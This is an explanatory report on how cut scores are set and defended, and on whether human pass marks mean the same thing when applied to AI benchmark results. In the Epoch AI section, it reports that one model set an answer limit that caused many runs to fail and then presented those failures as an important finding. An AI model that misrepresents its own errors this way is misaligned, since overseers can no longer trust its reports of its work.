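Across all 18 tests, the median gap between the strictest and most lenient methods was about 26 percentage points. It is unclear whether this improves on Jaeger's results. The strictest method typically failed 1.4 times as many students as the most lenient, compared with 2.7 times in Jaeger's results. But Kentucky's standards were demanding, and when most students fail under every method, the ratio of failure rates can't be very large. The most lenient method typically passed 2.6 times as many students as the strictest.

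The gap was smaller in a later language-testing example, Pill and McNamara's study of the Occupational English Test. Under the clinicians' standard 14 doctors failed, compared with 10 under the old system, a ratio of 1.4, although the marking criteria had also changed. These tests differ too much to show a trend, but Kentucky's results show that newer methods did not solve the problem.

### Where the disagreement comes from

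Some of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves. Nedelsky's method tends to give low cut scores, bookmark results depend on the response probability, and contrasting-groups results depend on who is in the two groups. *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods*, which used basic skills tests at eight schools, found that the borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods gave similar results when judges classified roughly equal numbers of students as masters and non-masters. The contrasting-groups cut score shifted when the ratio of masters to non-masters changed.

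The judges matter at least as much. In a 1980 study that Linn describes, separate panels of teachers, school administrators and counselors set pass marks for a North Carolina test. Depending on the panel, 9 to 30 percent of students would have failed reading, and 14 to 71 percent would have failed mathematics.

Bontempo and colleagues combined more than 90 comparisons from ten articles and found at least as much variation within methods as between them. One of their analyses suggested that Nedelsky's method gives lower cut scores than Angoff's and that the borderline-group method gives higher ones, but neither difference was statistically significant once they allowed for random variation between studies. They admit that their analysis had little power to detect differences, so it is too weak to support their suggestion that examiners can choose a method mainly for its convenience.

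Methods can also agree. In *Estimating Criterion-Referenced Standards for Multiple-Choice Examinations*, Hughes, Schumacher and Wright (1984) tried four methods on a medical exam, and three gave similar standards.

Specialists disagree about how much these gaps matter. Ronald Hambleton argued in 1978 that nobody should expect two methods to give the same result when they give judges different instructions. Kaftandjieva replies that shoppers expect five apples to weigh about the same on any scale, and that two cut scores for the same standard on the same test should also be about the same. Hambleton's point explains the gap, but whether a model reaches expert level can still depend on a choice of method that most readers never hear about. If one method sets the cut score at 50 percent and another sets it at 70, a model that scores 60 passes under the first and fails under the second.

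### Glass's argument against cut scores

The best-known critic of cut scores is Gene Glass, then at the University of Colorado. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, wrote that every attempt to derive one "is either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". He published the argument in a journal in 1978. It has five steps:

1. Skill varies continuously, with no natural break between competence and incompetence.
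2. Any cut score therefore depends on a choice that the evidence doesn't settle.
3. Judges make that choice in very different ways.
4. Arbitrary cut scores can do harm.
5. It is often better to use test results without one.

For the first step, Glass asks how slowly someone can type and still work as a secretary. Any minimum speed above zero will exclude some people who could do the job. He compares minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", an idea that toxicologists abandoned because no dose kills every animal of a species while a slightly smaller one kills none.

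The second step also applies to methods that seem purely empirical. In a 1972 study, James Block taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-graders, divided into groups that had to reach different levels of mastery. Students learned most when they had to master 95 percent of the material, but they liked algebra best when the requirement was 85 percent. A teacher can't choose between these requirements from the data alone, because the choice depends on how much enjoyment matters compared with learning. The contrasting-groups formula also requires someone to decide how much worse it is to pass a non-expert than to fail an expert.

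Glass's evidence for the third step was a comparison by Barbara Andrew and James Hecht. Eight judges used two methods to set a standard for a 180-item certification exam. With Nedelsky's method, they concluded that a minimally competent person should answer 46 percent of the questions correctly. With Robert Ebel's method, in which judges sort questions by difficulty and relevance, the figure was 69 percent. Glass estimated that 63 percent of candidates would pass under the first standard and 7 percent under the second. These pass rates are rough because he had to assume that scores followed a bell curve centered on 50 percent.

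His example of harm is a Florida school district that in 1975 replaced its definition of intellectual disability, an IQ below 75, with one that combined several cut-offs. Far fewer children met the new definition, and regular classes filled with pupils whom the teachers had no training to teach. After a chaotic month, the district brought back the old definition. This is good evidence against changing a cut score without checking the consequences, but weaker evidence against having one, because the district restored order by returning to a cut score that was just as arbitrary.

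### Popham, Kane and Cizek

W. James Popham replied in 1978 that a standard can depend on judgment without being capricious. A judge who studies the test, knows the work and gives reasons differs greatly from a teacher who picks 70 percent because it sounds right. This answers part of Glass's complaint, since he had described colleagues who chose round numbers that way. But the judges in Andrew and Hecht's study weren't capricious, and their two standards were still 23 points apart.

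Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven also defended cut scores by their results. By Dorn's summary in *Cut scores and democracy*, they thought an arbitrary cut score was justified if people used it to improve education, though Dorn isn't sure this summary is fair. Scriven told Glass that having no standards would do more harm than having arbitrary ones. Glass thought this was sometimes false and that having nothing could be "safer and better than an arbitrary something". They disagreed partly about facts, and who is right probably depends on how the cut score is used. By 1997, according to Kaftandjieva, Popham considered it "silly" to look for an accurate standard and thought consequences mattered most.

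Michael Kane accepts that there is no correct cut score to discover. "There is no gold standard," he wrote in 1994. "There is not even a silver standard." He treats a cut score as a policy, which is legitimate if an authorized body adopts it in a reasonable way and its consequences are good. A voting age of 18 is a similar policy. People don't suddenly become politically mature at 18, but elections need a rule, and a legislature has the authority to make one.

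In 1993, Gregory Cizek defined standard setting by its procedure, as correctly applying "a prescribed, rational system of rules" to arrive at a number that divides levels of performance. He explains that the definition deliberately avoids any reference to a true cut score. It draws on the legal idea of due process, which requires a court to follow fair and known rules whoever is on trial.

### Does due process answer Glass?

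If both panel meetings in Andrew and Hecht's study followed every rule, then under Cizek's definition 46 percent and 69 percent would both be properly set standards for the same exam. Requiring due process rules out careless or self-interested standards, but it provides no basis for choosing between two careful ones.

Cizek replaces Glass's question of whether anything makes one cut score more correct than another with the question of what would entitle an organization to use the one it has. Cizek's question is the practical one for a licensing board, which has to pass or fail every candidate. Even Glass wrote that "arbitrariness is no bogeyman" when a decision is necessary.

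The defense is less convincing when nobody has to make a decision. A developer who announces that a model has reached expert level is usually making a factual claim. No law requires the announcement, and no public body has authorized the developer to define "expert". Good procedure can make the claim more credible, but a reader still needs to know whether a different careful panel would have supported it.

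### Reporting norms where no cut score is needed

Linn concludes from this dispute that examiners should set cut scores as well as they can for licensing and certification, where they are essential. He thinks cut scores do more harm than good when used to track the progress of schools or states. He cites figures from around 2003 on the share of American fourth-graders who were proficient readers. It was 24, 40 and 55 percent according to three test publishers and 31 percent according to the national school survey, so a parent could learn very little from the word "proficient".

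Linn recommends comparing scores with those of a known group. For example, a state could report that three-quarters of its students now score above the median from ten years ago. It could also show questions that students at a given level can and can't answer, which describes their ability without dividing them into categories.

The same approach would work for many AI benchmarks. "The model scored higher than 14 of 20 practicing translators" is easier to check than "the model reached expert level". Norms involve choices too, as the different percentiles reported for GPT-4's bar exam score showed, but a reader can see which group the developer chose and object to it. A developer who must make a decision, such as when to add safeguards, still needs a threshold.

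### Three kinds of evidence for a cut score

Someone who does need a cut score can defend it with procedural, internal and external evidence.

Procedural evidence concerns how the panel worked. Critics will want to know whether the judges were qualified, practiced before making their ratings, and felt free to disagree with the majority. Organizers usually ask the judges about this in a survey at the end. An evaluation of one North Carolina workshop, published by the state's education department (NCDPI), concludes that policymakers should have confidence in the cut scores unless the panelists' own evaluations suggest otherwise. The evaluator knew the plan well because he was also a technical adviser to the department, but an observer with no connection to the department would have been more persuasive.

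Internal evidence concerns consistency, and above all whether another panel would have set a similar cut score. The agreement among the members of one panel is a poor guide to this, because they have heard the same discussion. Linn recommends setting up two independent panels with similar judges, the same instructions and equally competent leaders. If one panel chose 62 percent and the other 67, the estimated standard error for a single panel would be

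|62 − 67| / √2 ≈ 3.5 points

Two panels give only a rough estimate, but it includes the influence of the leader and the discussion, which the usual formula leaves out. It doesn't include the effect of the method or of recruiting a different kind of judge. The teachers, administrators and counselors in North Carolina would probably have disagreed with one another no matter how many panels each group had.

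External evidence comes from outside the panel's procedure. One source is a second method, as Jaeger recommended. If an Angoff panel and a separate body-of-work panel both set the cut score at about 62 percent, the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of either method. Both panels could still be wrong if they worked from the same unrealistic description of an expert.

*Using the Results of Multiple Standard Setting Methods to Inform Policy* (2017) notes that specialists have had little guidance on how to advise policymakers when the methods disagree. Kentucky's committees didn't simply average the three results. The share of students who reached their recommended standard was closest to the bookmark result on 12 of the 18 tests and to the contrasting-groups result on the other six, but never to the Jaeger-Mills result, which was the strictest on nearly every test. The committees may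 have had good reasons, but using several methods gives less protection against bias if a committee can set aside the one it likes least. An AI developer should decide how to combine the results before seeing them.

The other source of external evidence is how well people on either side of the cut score do at work. If translators who score just above it make as many serious mistakes at work as those just below it, the cut score isn't separating them usefully. Such studies are slow, and they need people from both sides to do the same work. This is rarely possible with licensing exams, because people who fail can't practice.

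### What professional standards require

The main rulebook for American testing is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish it jointly. It isn't law, but US courts treat it as an authority on good testing practice.

Requirements for cut scores have grown over time. Kaftandjieva counts two standards on the technical quality of cut scores in the 1985 edition and seven in the 1999 edition. The 1999 edition asks examiners to:

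- document the reasons for a cut score and the procedure behind it
- design the judges' task so that they can make reasonable use of their knowledge and experience
- base cut scores on data about relevant outcomes where feasible
- report the standard error of measurement near each cut score
- estimate how many people would get the same classification if they took the test twice

The current edition of the *Standards* dates from 2014. Owens and Foley (2021), in *Integrating Decision-makers Into the Standard Setting Process*, quote its rule that the pass mark for a professional credential should depend on the knowledge and skills the work requires, and that examiners should not adjust it "to control the number or proportion of persons passing the test". AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the committee revising this edition, and the program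 of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists joint sessions on the revision that April.

For language exams, the Council of Europe's 2009 manual on linking tests to the CEFR calls for procedural, internal and external evidence. Kaftandjieva points out in an earlier supplement to the manual that every way of linking an exam to the CEFR involves standard setting at some stage. An exam board that borrows its levels from another exam therefore inherits any mistakes in that exam's cut scores.

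The rule against controlling pass rates seems to conflict with common practice. A panel only recommends a cut score, and the board that makes the final decision often sees projected pass rates first. Judges who set a cut score with the Hofstee method also state the lowest and highest pass rates they would accept. Owens and Foley argue that policymakers have the authority to consider such information but should justify any departure from the panel's recommendation. A board can reasonably use pass rates to detect a mistake, such as a cut score that most competent practitioners would fail to reach, but not to meet a quota.

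The developer of an AI benchmark may therefore check a proposed cut score against the results of practicing experts, but changing it after seeing which models pass would break the spirit of the rule. Owens and Foley quote another guideline, from the Buros Center for Testing, that would make such changes visible. Under it, organizations should publish the panel's recommendation, an estimate of how much the judges varied, and the cut score finally adopted.

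### Reporting error near the cut score

Suppose the expert-level cut score on a 200-item benchmark is 62 percent, as the Angoff panel set it in the earlier example, and a model scores 66 percent. The model has answered 132 items correctly, eight more than it needed. Whether this lead is meaningful depends on the error in both the model's score and the cut score.

If we treat the 200 items as a random sample of the questions that the developer could have asked, the standard error of the model's score is

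√(0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 3.3 points

The four judges' cut score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. For two independent errors, the standard error of the difference is

√(3.3² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.8 points

The 4-point lead is therefore about 0.8 standard errors. A model whose real ability was exactly at the standard would do at least this well about one time in five. The 95 percent interval for the lead runs from about −5 to 13 points, so the result doesn't show whether the model is above or below expert level. With errors of this size, the model would need to score at least 71 to 72 percent to be clearly above the cut.

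Even with an unlimited number of items, the lead would be only 1.1 standard errors, because the uncertainty in the cut score would remain. To make a 4-point lead convincing, the developer would need something like 800 items and 38 judges.

A simple way to report this uncertainty is to show how the result changes as the cut score moves. Owens and Foley give an example from a certification exam with a cut score of 38 points. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the model.

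| Cut score | Certification candidates who pass | Model with 66% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors lower | 72% | Passes (cut at 55%) |
| 1 standard error lower | 69% | Passes (cut at 58.5%) |
| As set | 59% | Passes (cut at 62%) |
| 1 standard error higher | 54% | Just passes (cut at 65.5%) |
| 2 standard errors higher | 41% | Fails (cut at 69%) |

The developer can also estimate how consistent the classification is. If the model's real accuracy is 66 percent and the cut stays at 62 percent, the model would pass about nine in ten tests of 200 similar items. It would get the same result on two such tests about 82 percent of the time.

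These figures do not include the uncertainty from the choice of method. If another method would typically move the cut by 5 points, the combined standard error rises from 4.8 to about 6.9 points, and the model's 4-point lead is then only 0.6 standard errors. The developer could fairly write: "The model scored 66 percent (standard error 3.3), against an Angoff cut score of 62 percent (standard error 3.5). This difference is too small to show that the model has reached expert level."

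## Whether a cut score set for people means the same for a machine

Nearly all the evidence examiners use to defend a cut score is about people. A developer who calls a model competent because it scored above the cut assumes that the score means the same for a machine as it does for a person.

### Four premises behind a pass

Suppose a panel sets the cut score of a medical translation exam at 62 percent. To conclude that a model well above it can do a medical translator's work, a hospital needs four premises:

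1. People who score above the cut can do the work.
2. The test samples abilities that matter in the work.
3. People who have the tested abilities usually have the necessary untested ones too.
4. All this holds for the model as well.

No exam covers a whole job, so employers assume that someone who has the tested abilities also has the untested ones. For trained people, this is often reasonable. Suppose lawyers' exam scores correlate at 0.7 with their skill at interviewing clients, because law schools teach both and diligent students learn both. Lawyers who score one standard deviation above average on the exam will be, on average, 0.7 standard deviations above average at interviewing, even though the exam includes no interviews. Most US states also require a law degree and check applicants' character, which covers some of what the exam leaves out.

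Some abilities are so common among people that examiners have no reason to test them. Anyone who can pass a bar exam can also remember what a client said a week ago. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but *A Definition of AGI* later gave it zero for storing new long-term memories.

The correlation of 0.7 describes lawyers, who share similar training and a human upbringing. It provides no evidence about a system that learned law mainly from text. The model may also have the abilities the exam doesn't test, but that would need to be tested. Romero and colleagues found that current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. Their scales depend partly on language models' estimates, but if the finding is right, an exam that mostly tests knowledge will make a model look better prepared for the work than it is.

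García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, examined a similar chain of reasoning, taken from Michael Kane's work on validity. They tested language models on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best result was 94.8 percent. They accepted the scoring, because each answer either matched the official key or didn't. They were less sure that the results would generalize to other questions and prompts, because each version of a model took each exam only once. They considered the step from exam answers to clinical competence untested.

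### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

A test has measurement invariance if its items measure the same ability in the same way in every group of test takers. Anyone with a given ability then has the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever group they belong to:

P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ)

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations and uses a personality test as its example. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes how the condition failed on such a test, partly because language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Ability tests have right answers, so they may not fail in the same way.

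When a single item breaks the condition, testers call it differential item functioning (DIF). In the Rasch model, DIF adds a term d to the item's difficulty for one of the groups:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b − d)))

If d were the same for every item, nobody could distinguish it from a difference in ability. Testers therefore look for items that are unusually hard or easy for a group compared with the rest of the test.

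Suppose a translation test consists of the five items from the bookmark example, whose order of difficulty differs between people and models. A borderline expert and a model both have an ability of 1.69.

| Item | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | Expert's chance | Model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a dose correctly | −1 | 2 | 94% | 42% |
| Keep a "not" in a long sentence | 0 | 1 | 84% | 67% |
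| Expand a common abbreviation | 1 | −1 | 67% | 94% |
| Name a rare disease | 2 | 0 | 42% | 84% |
| Notice an ambiguity in the original | 3 | 3 | 21% | 21% |
| Expected score | | | 62% | 62% |

The totals are equal, but the model gets more than half of the doses wrong. A hospital that knows only human translators would not expect someone who can name rare diseases to get so many doses wrong.

Equal totals on one version of the test may not carry over to the next. Suppose the next version has two items like the first, two like the second and one like the third. This version is easier for people, so examiners raise the cut score to 85 percent to keep the standard the same. The model still scores about 62 percent and now fails by a wide margin, although neither the model nor the standard has changed.

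Detecting differential item functioning (DIF) usually takes large samples from both groups, and a single model is only one test taker. Pooling many models gives results about models in general, not about the one a hospital wants to use. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested AI benchmarks for DIF, with languages as the groups. On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3 percent of the items functioned differently in other languages than in English. Across that benchmark and MMLU, the chance of a correct answer on the affected items shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. The mathematics was supposed to be the same in every language, though translation errors may explain some of the difference.

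An item with DIF isn't necessarily faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which analyzed 42,180 items from school tests, found that many words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. In the translation example, removing the dose item would make the test more invariant but hide the model's most dangerous weakness.

### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

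A simpler check is to compare how hard each question is for people and for models. García-Hidalgo and colleagues did this for 828 of the Spanish questions, using 12 configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 with different settings and prompts. The share of candidates who answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.40 with the share of configurations that did.

That correlation would be well below 1 even if people and models agreed completely about which questions were harder, because all 12 configurations answered 81 percent of the questions correctly, leaving few errors to analyze. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if the questions had the same order of difficulty for everyone and the models were simply better by a constant amount. The simulations predicted a correlation of about 0.63, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.66. The real correlation was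 clearly lower, so a uniform advantage doesn't explain the models' results. The researchers say that this is not a formal test of measurement invariance.

In their analysis of mistakes, however, the models' wrong answers matched the candidates' most popular wrong answer about as often as expected from how candidates' own mistakes were distributed. People and models may therefore be prone to the same wrong answers, even if they miss different questions.

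Other studies of individual questions have mostly found weak to moderate agreement between what people and models find difficult. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used *New York Times* word puzzles, each with results from 10,000 solvers, and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. For competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between human difficulty ratings and difficulties estimated from 35 models' answers. Ignoring ties, when two problems were chosen at random, the one people rated harder was also harder for models about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

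Agreement also varies by subject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models' confidence in the correct answers with real students' success rates. Correlations were highest, at 0.32 to 0.56, for reading questions for B1-level learners of English. On some history questions for American fourth-graders, a few models were more confident when children found the question harder. *Assessing the Efficacy of Ortho GPT* found no meaningful correlation between models' and medical students' results on an orthopedics exam.

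Evidence that people and models find the same tasks difficult is stronger when the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks using only models' answers. This difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of the time people needed. They used this relationship to estimate human times for new benchmarks, and found that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50 percent success rate doubles about every six months, similar to METR's trend. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models did better on the Japanese medical exam questions that students found easy than on those they found difficult. The gap was small, however, and three of the models scored above 90 percent on the difficult questions.

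These results are compatible with the weaker correlations. A task that takes a person two days is likely to be harder for a model than one that takes two minutes, but two questions from the same exam may differ too little in difficulty for the order to be the same for people and models. Cut scores often depend on such small differences between questions.

Even large differences in how hard tasks are for people leave many exceptions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on computer tasks, classifies a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30 percent of the available credit.

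| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks that are hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Quick tasks tended to be easier for agents, as expected, but nearly half of them were still hard. An employer who watches a new colleague complete a two-hour task can reasonably skip checking the ten-minute ones, but it would be a mistake to do the same with an agent.

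Models' predictions of which questions people find hard can't replace testing people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' predictions agreed more with one another than with real students' results, and that GPT-5's predictions were less accurate than those of the older GPT-4.1.

### Questions the model has already seen

An exam with 200 questions is useful because those questions stand in for thousands of others. If a test taker has memorized some of the answers, the score no longer represents performance on the rest. Suppose a model can answer a share k of new questions and has memorized a share m of the benchmark. Its expected score is

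m + (1 − m) × k

A model that can answer 55 percent of new questions and has memorized 20 percent of the benchmark will score

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 64 percent

A model that would score 55 percent on a fresh test could reach a cut of 62 percent by memorizing about 16 percent of the questions.

A language model's training data may include a large part of the public internet, including the benchmark and its answers. People also practice with old exam papers, which is one reason examiners keep writing new questions, but a candidate can study only so many. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite studies that found leakage of up to about 92 percent and lower scores after researchers reworded the questions. They used recent exams, but caution that a model may still have seen the questions or similar material.

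Models can also use clues unrelated to the subject. On the Spanish exams, always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers found no clear sign that the models relied on such surface features, and a score above 90 percent requires much more than that. On a hard benchmark with a low cut score, though, a gain of about 10 points could decide whether a model passes.

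Training on many similar questions is harder to deal with than memorization. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares it to teaching high school students to the SAT, the US college admissions test. Reworded or new questions can reveal memorized answers, but they won't expose this problem, because the model may really be able to answer new questions of the same kind. The training weakens the link between exam skill and everything else the job requires, and only tests of other kinds of work can show whether that link still holds.

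### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tried to test that link directly by giving models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks. Graders score each result against a rubric, a list of what an employee's work would have to get right. A score of 100 percent means Epoch would be content to automate the task.

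Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, averaging 65 percent. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the work, because models may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A colleague who submitted this would have to redo it, however good the rest of the report was.

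*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which the group published in November, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. An employer choosing between them by the index alone would have had no reason to expect this gap.

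A benchmark of short questions could easily miss the weaknesses the models showed in research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have solved the problem.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. Whether that was good enough depends on whether they are held to the standard of a contractor or an Epoch employee, just as a person may be good enough for one employer but not another.

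The study is good evidence that similar benchmark results can go with different abilities at work, but it has limits as evidence about human cut scores. The index has no cut score set for people, and people with equal exam results also differ at work. The study also used one employer's standard rather than a profession's, and Epoch's staff may care about things that other researchers would ignore, such as the house style for charts. The result also depends on which tasks were included. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. If the task had stayed in, the result might have been "one" instead of "none on any task". It would also help to know how often employees meet every item in the rubric, since even good work may miss a few.

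### Separate minimums and a single total

A developer can make a human cut score safer to use on a model by adopting a conjunctive rule, which requires a separate minimum score for each ability. Under a compensatory rule, only the total counts, so strengths can offset weaknesses.

Suppose the translation exam has three parts with 40 items each. The table compares a compensatory cut of 62 percent with a conjunctive rule that requires 55 percent on every part.

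| | Doses and drug names | Medical terms | Patient leaflets | Total | Compensatory rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First translator | 66% | 60% | 63% | 63% | Pass | Pass |
| Second translator | 75% | 70% | 53% | 66% | Pass | Fail |
| Model | 40% | 92% | 66% | 66% | Pass | Fail |

The two rules often give the same result for trained people because their skills tend to go together. Few translators know nearly every medical term but get most doses wrong. The rules are more likely to give different results for a model with an unusual mix of skills, and this model would pass under the compensatory rule.

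Real models' total scores can also hide differences in particular skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so a company choosing a model for programming would have done better to use those scores than the total.

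Separate minimums also have a drawback, as the second translator shows. With 40 items in a part, the standard error of a score near 55 percent is about 8 points, so a shortfall of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The risk of failing by bad luck grows with the number of parts. Someone with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each part has a 73 percent chance of passing all three and a 35 percent chance of passing ten, the number of faculties in Google DeepMind's proposal. A sensible compromise is to combine a cut score for the total with a few strict minimums where mistakes are dangerous, and to include enough items in those parts to measure performance precisely.

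Even a conjunctive rule covers only the abilities someone thought to test. A model could pass every part and still forget its instructions after a week or send a patient's letter to the wrong person.

### Checking the cut against samples of work

Developers can find weaknesses that nobody anticipated by comparing benchmark scores with samples of actual work. They could give real translation jobs to models on both sides of the cut, have professionals judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and see whether models above the cut reliably produce acceptable work. Licensing boards can rarely do this, because people who fail the exam aren't allowed to practice. But a developer can give the same work to a model that failed, as long as no one uses the results.

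The work samples might look like those in the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with one from a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8 percent of projects. The figure was 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, and 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index launched.

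A cut score that works for today's models may not work for later ones. If a developer trains its next model heavily on benchmark-style questions, the model's scores could rise faster than the quality of its work, and a score of 62 percent would then indicate worse work than it did before. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison for each major new model, which is expensive but easier than following thousands of newly licensed professionals for several years.

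The easiest fix is to make a narrower claim. A claim about a model's accuracy on 200 discharge letters doesn't depend on the third and fourth premises, because it doesn't cover untested abilities.

### When a human-like pattern of skill doesn't matter

Some people would object that this demands too much of machines. People trust a calculator's sums even though it doesn't do arithmetic the way they do and can't write a letter. If a model does a task well, it shouldn't matter whether the same parts are hard for it as for people, or whether it has the other skills of people who do that task.

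The objection is right when the test consists of the work itself, or a representative sample of it, under realistic conditions. A hospital that tests a model on a random sample of its own discharge letters doesn't need to assume that the model has other, untested abilities, because it has tested the one it wants. It doesn't need measurement invariance either, provided it weights mistakes by how much harm they would do. Epoch applied this reasoning to its basic charts, which it now partly automates without requiring the model to be a good designer in general.

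The argument is weaker when the work can change. A translator who handles this year's letters well will probably cope with a new form or a new department, but a model's success on the old letters is less of a guide to how it will handle new ones if it relies on different abilities from the translator's. The hospital would need to test the model again when the letters changed.

Different patterns of error also matter when people check the work. An editor used to human translators will look closely at the rare disease, which people often get wrong, and skim the dose, which they usually get right. In the five-item example, this editor would skim past most of the model's dose errors. Kang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in questions about images, where people mostly missed small details while models made errors across many kinds of question. The hospital can still use the model, but it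 should first find out where the model goes wrong and tell the editor to check the doses.
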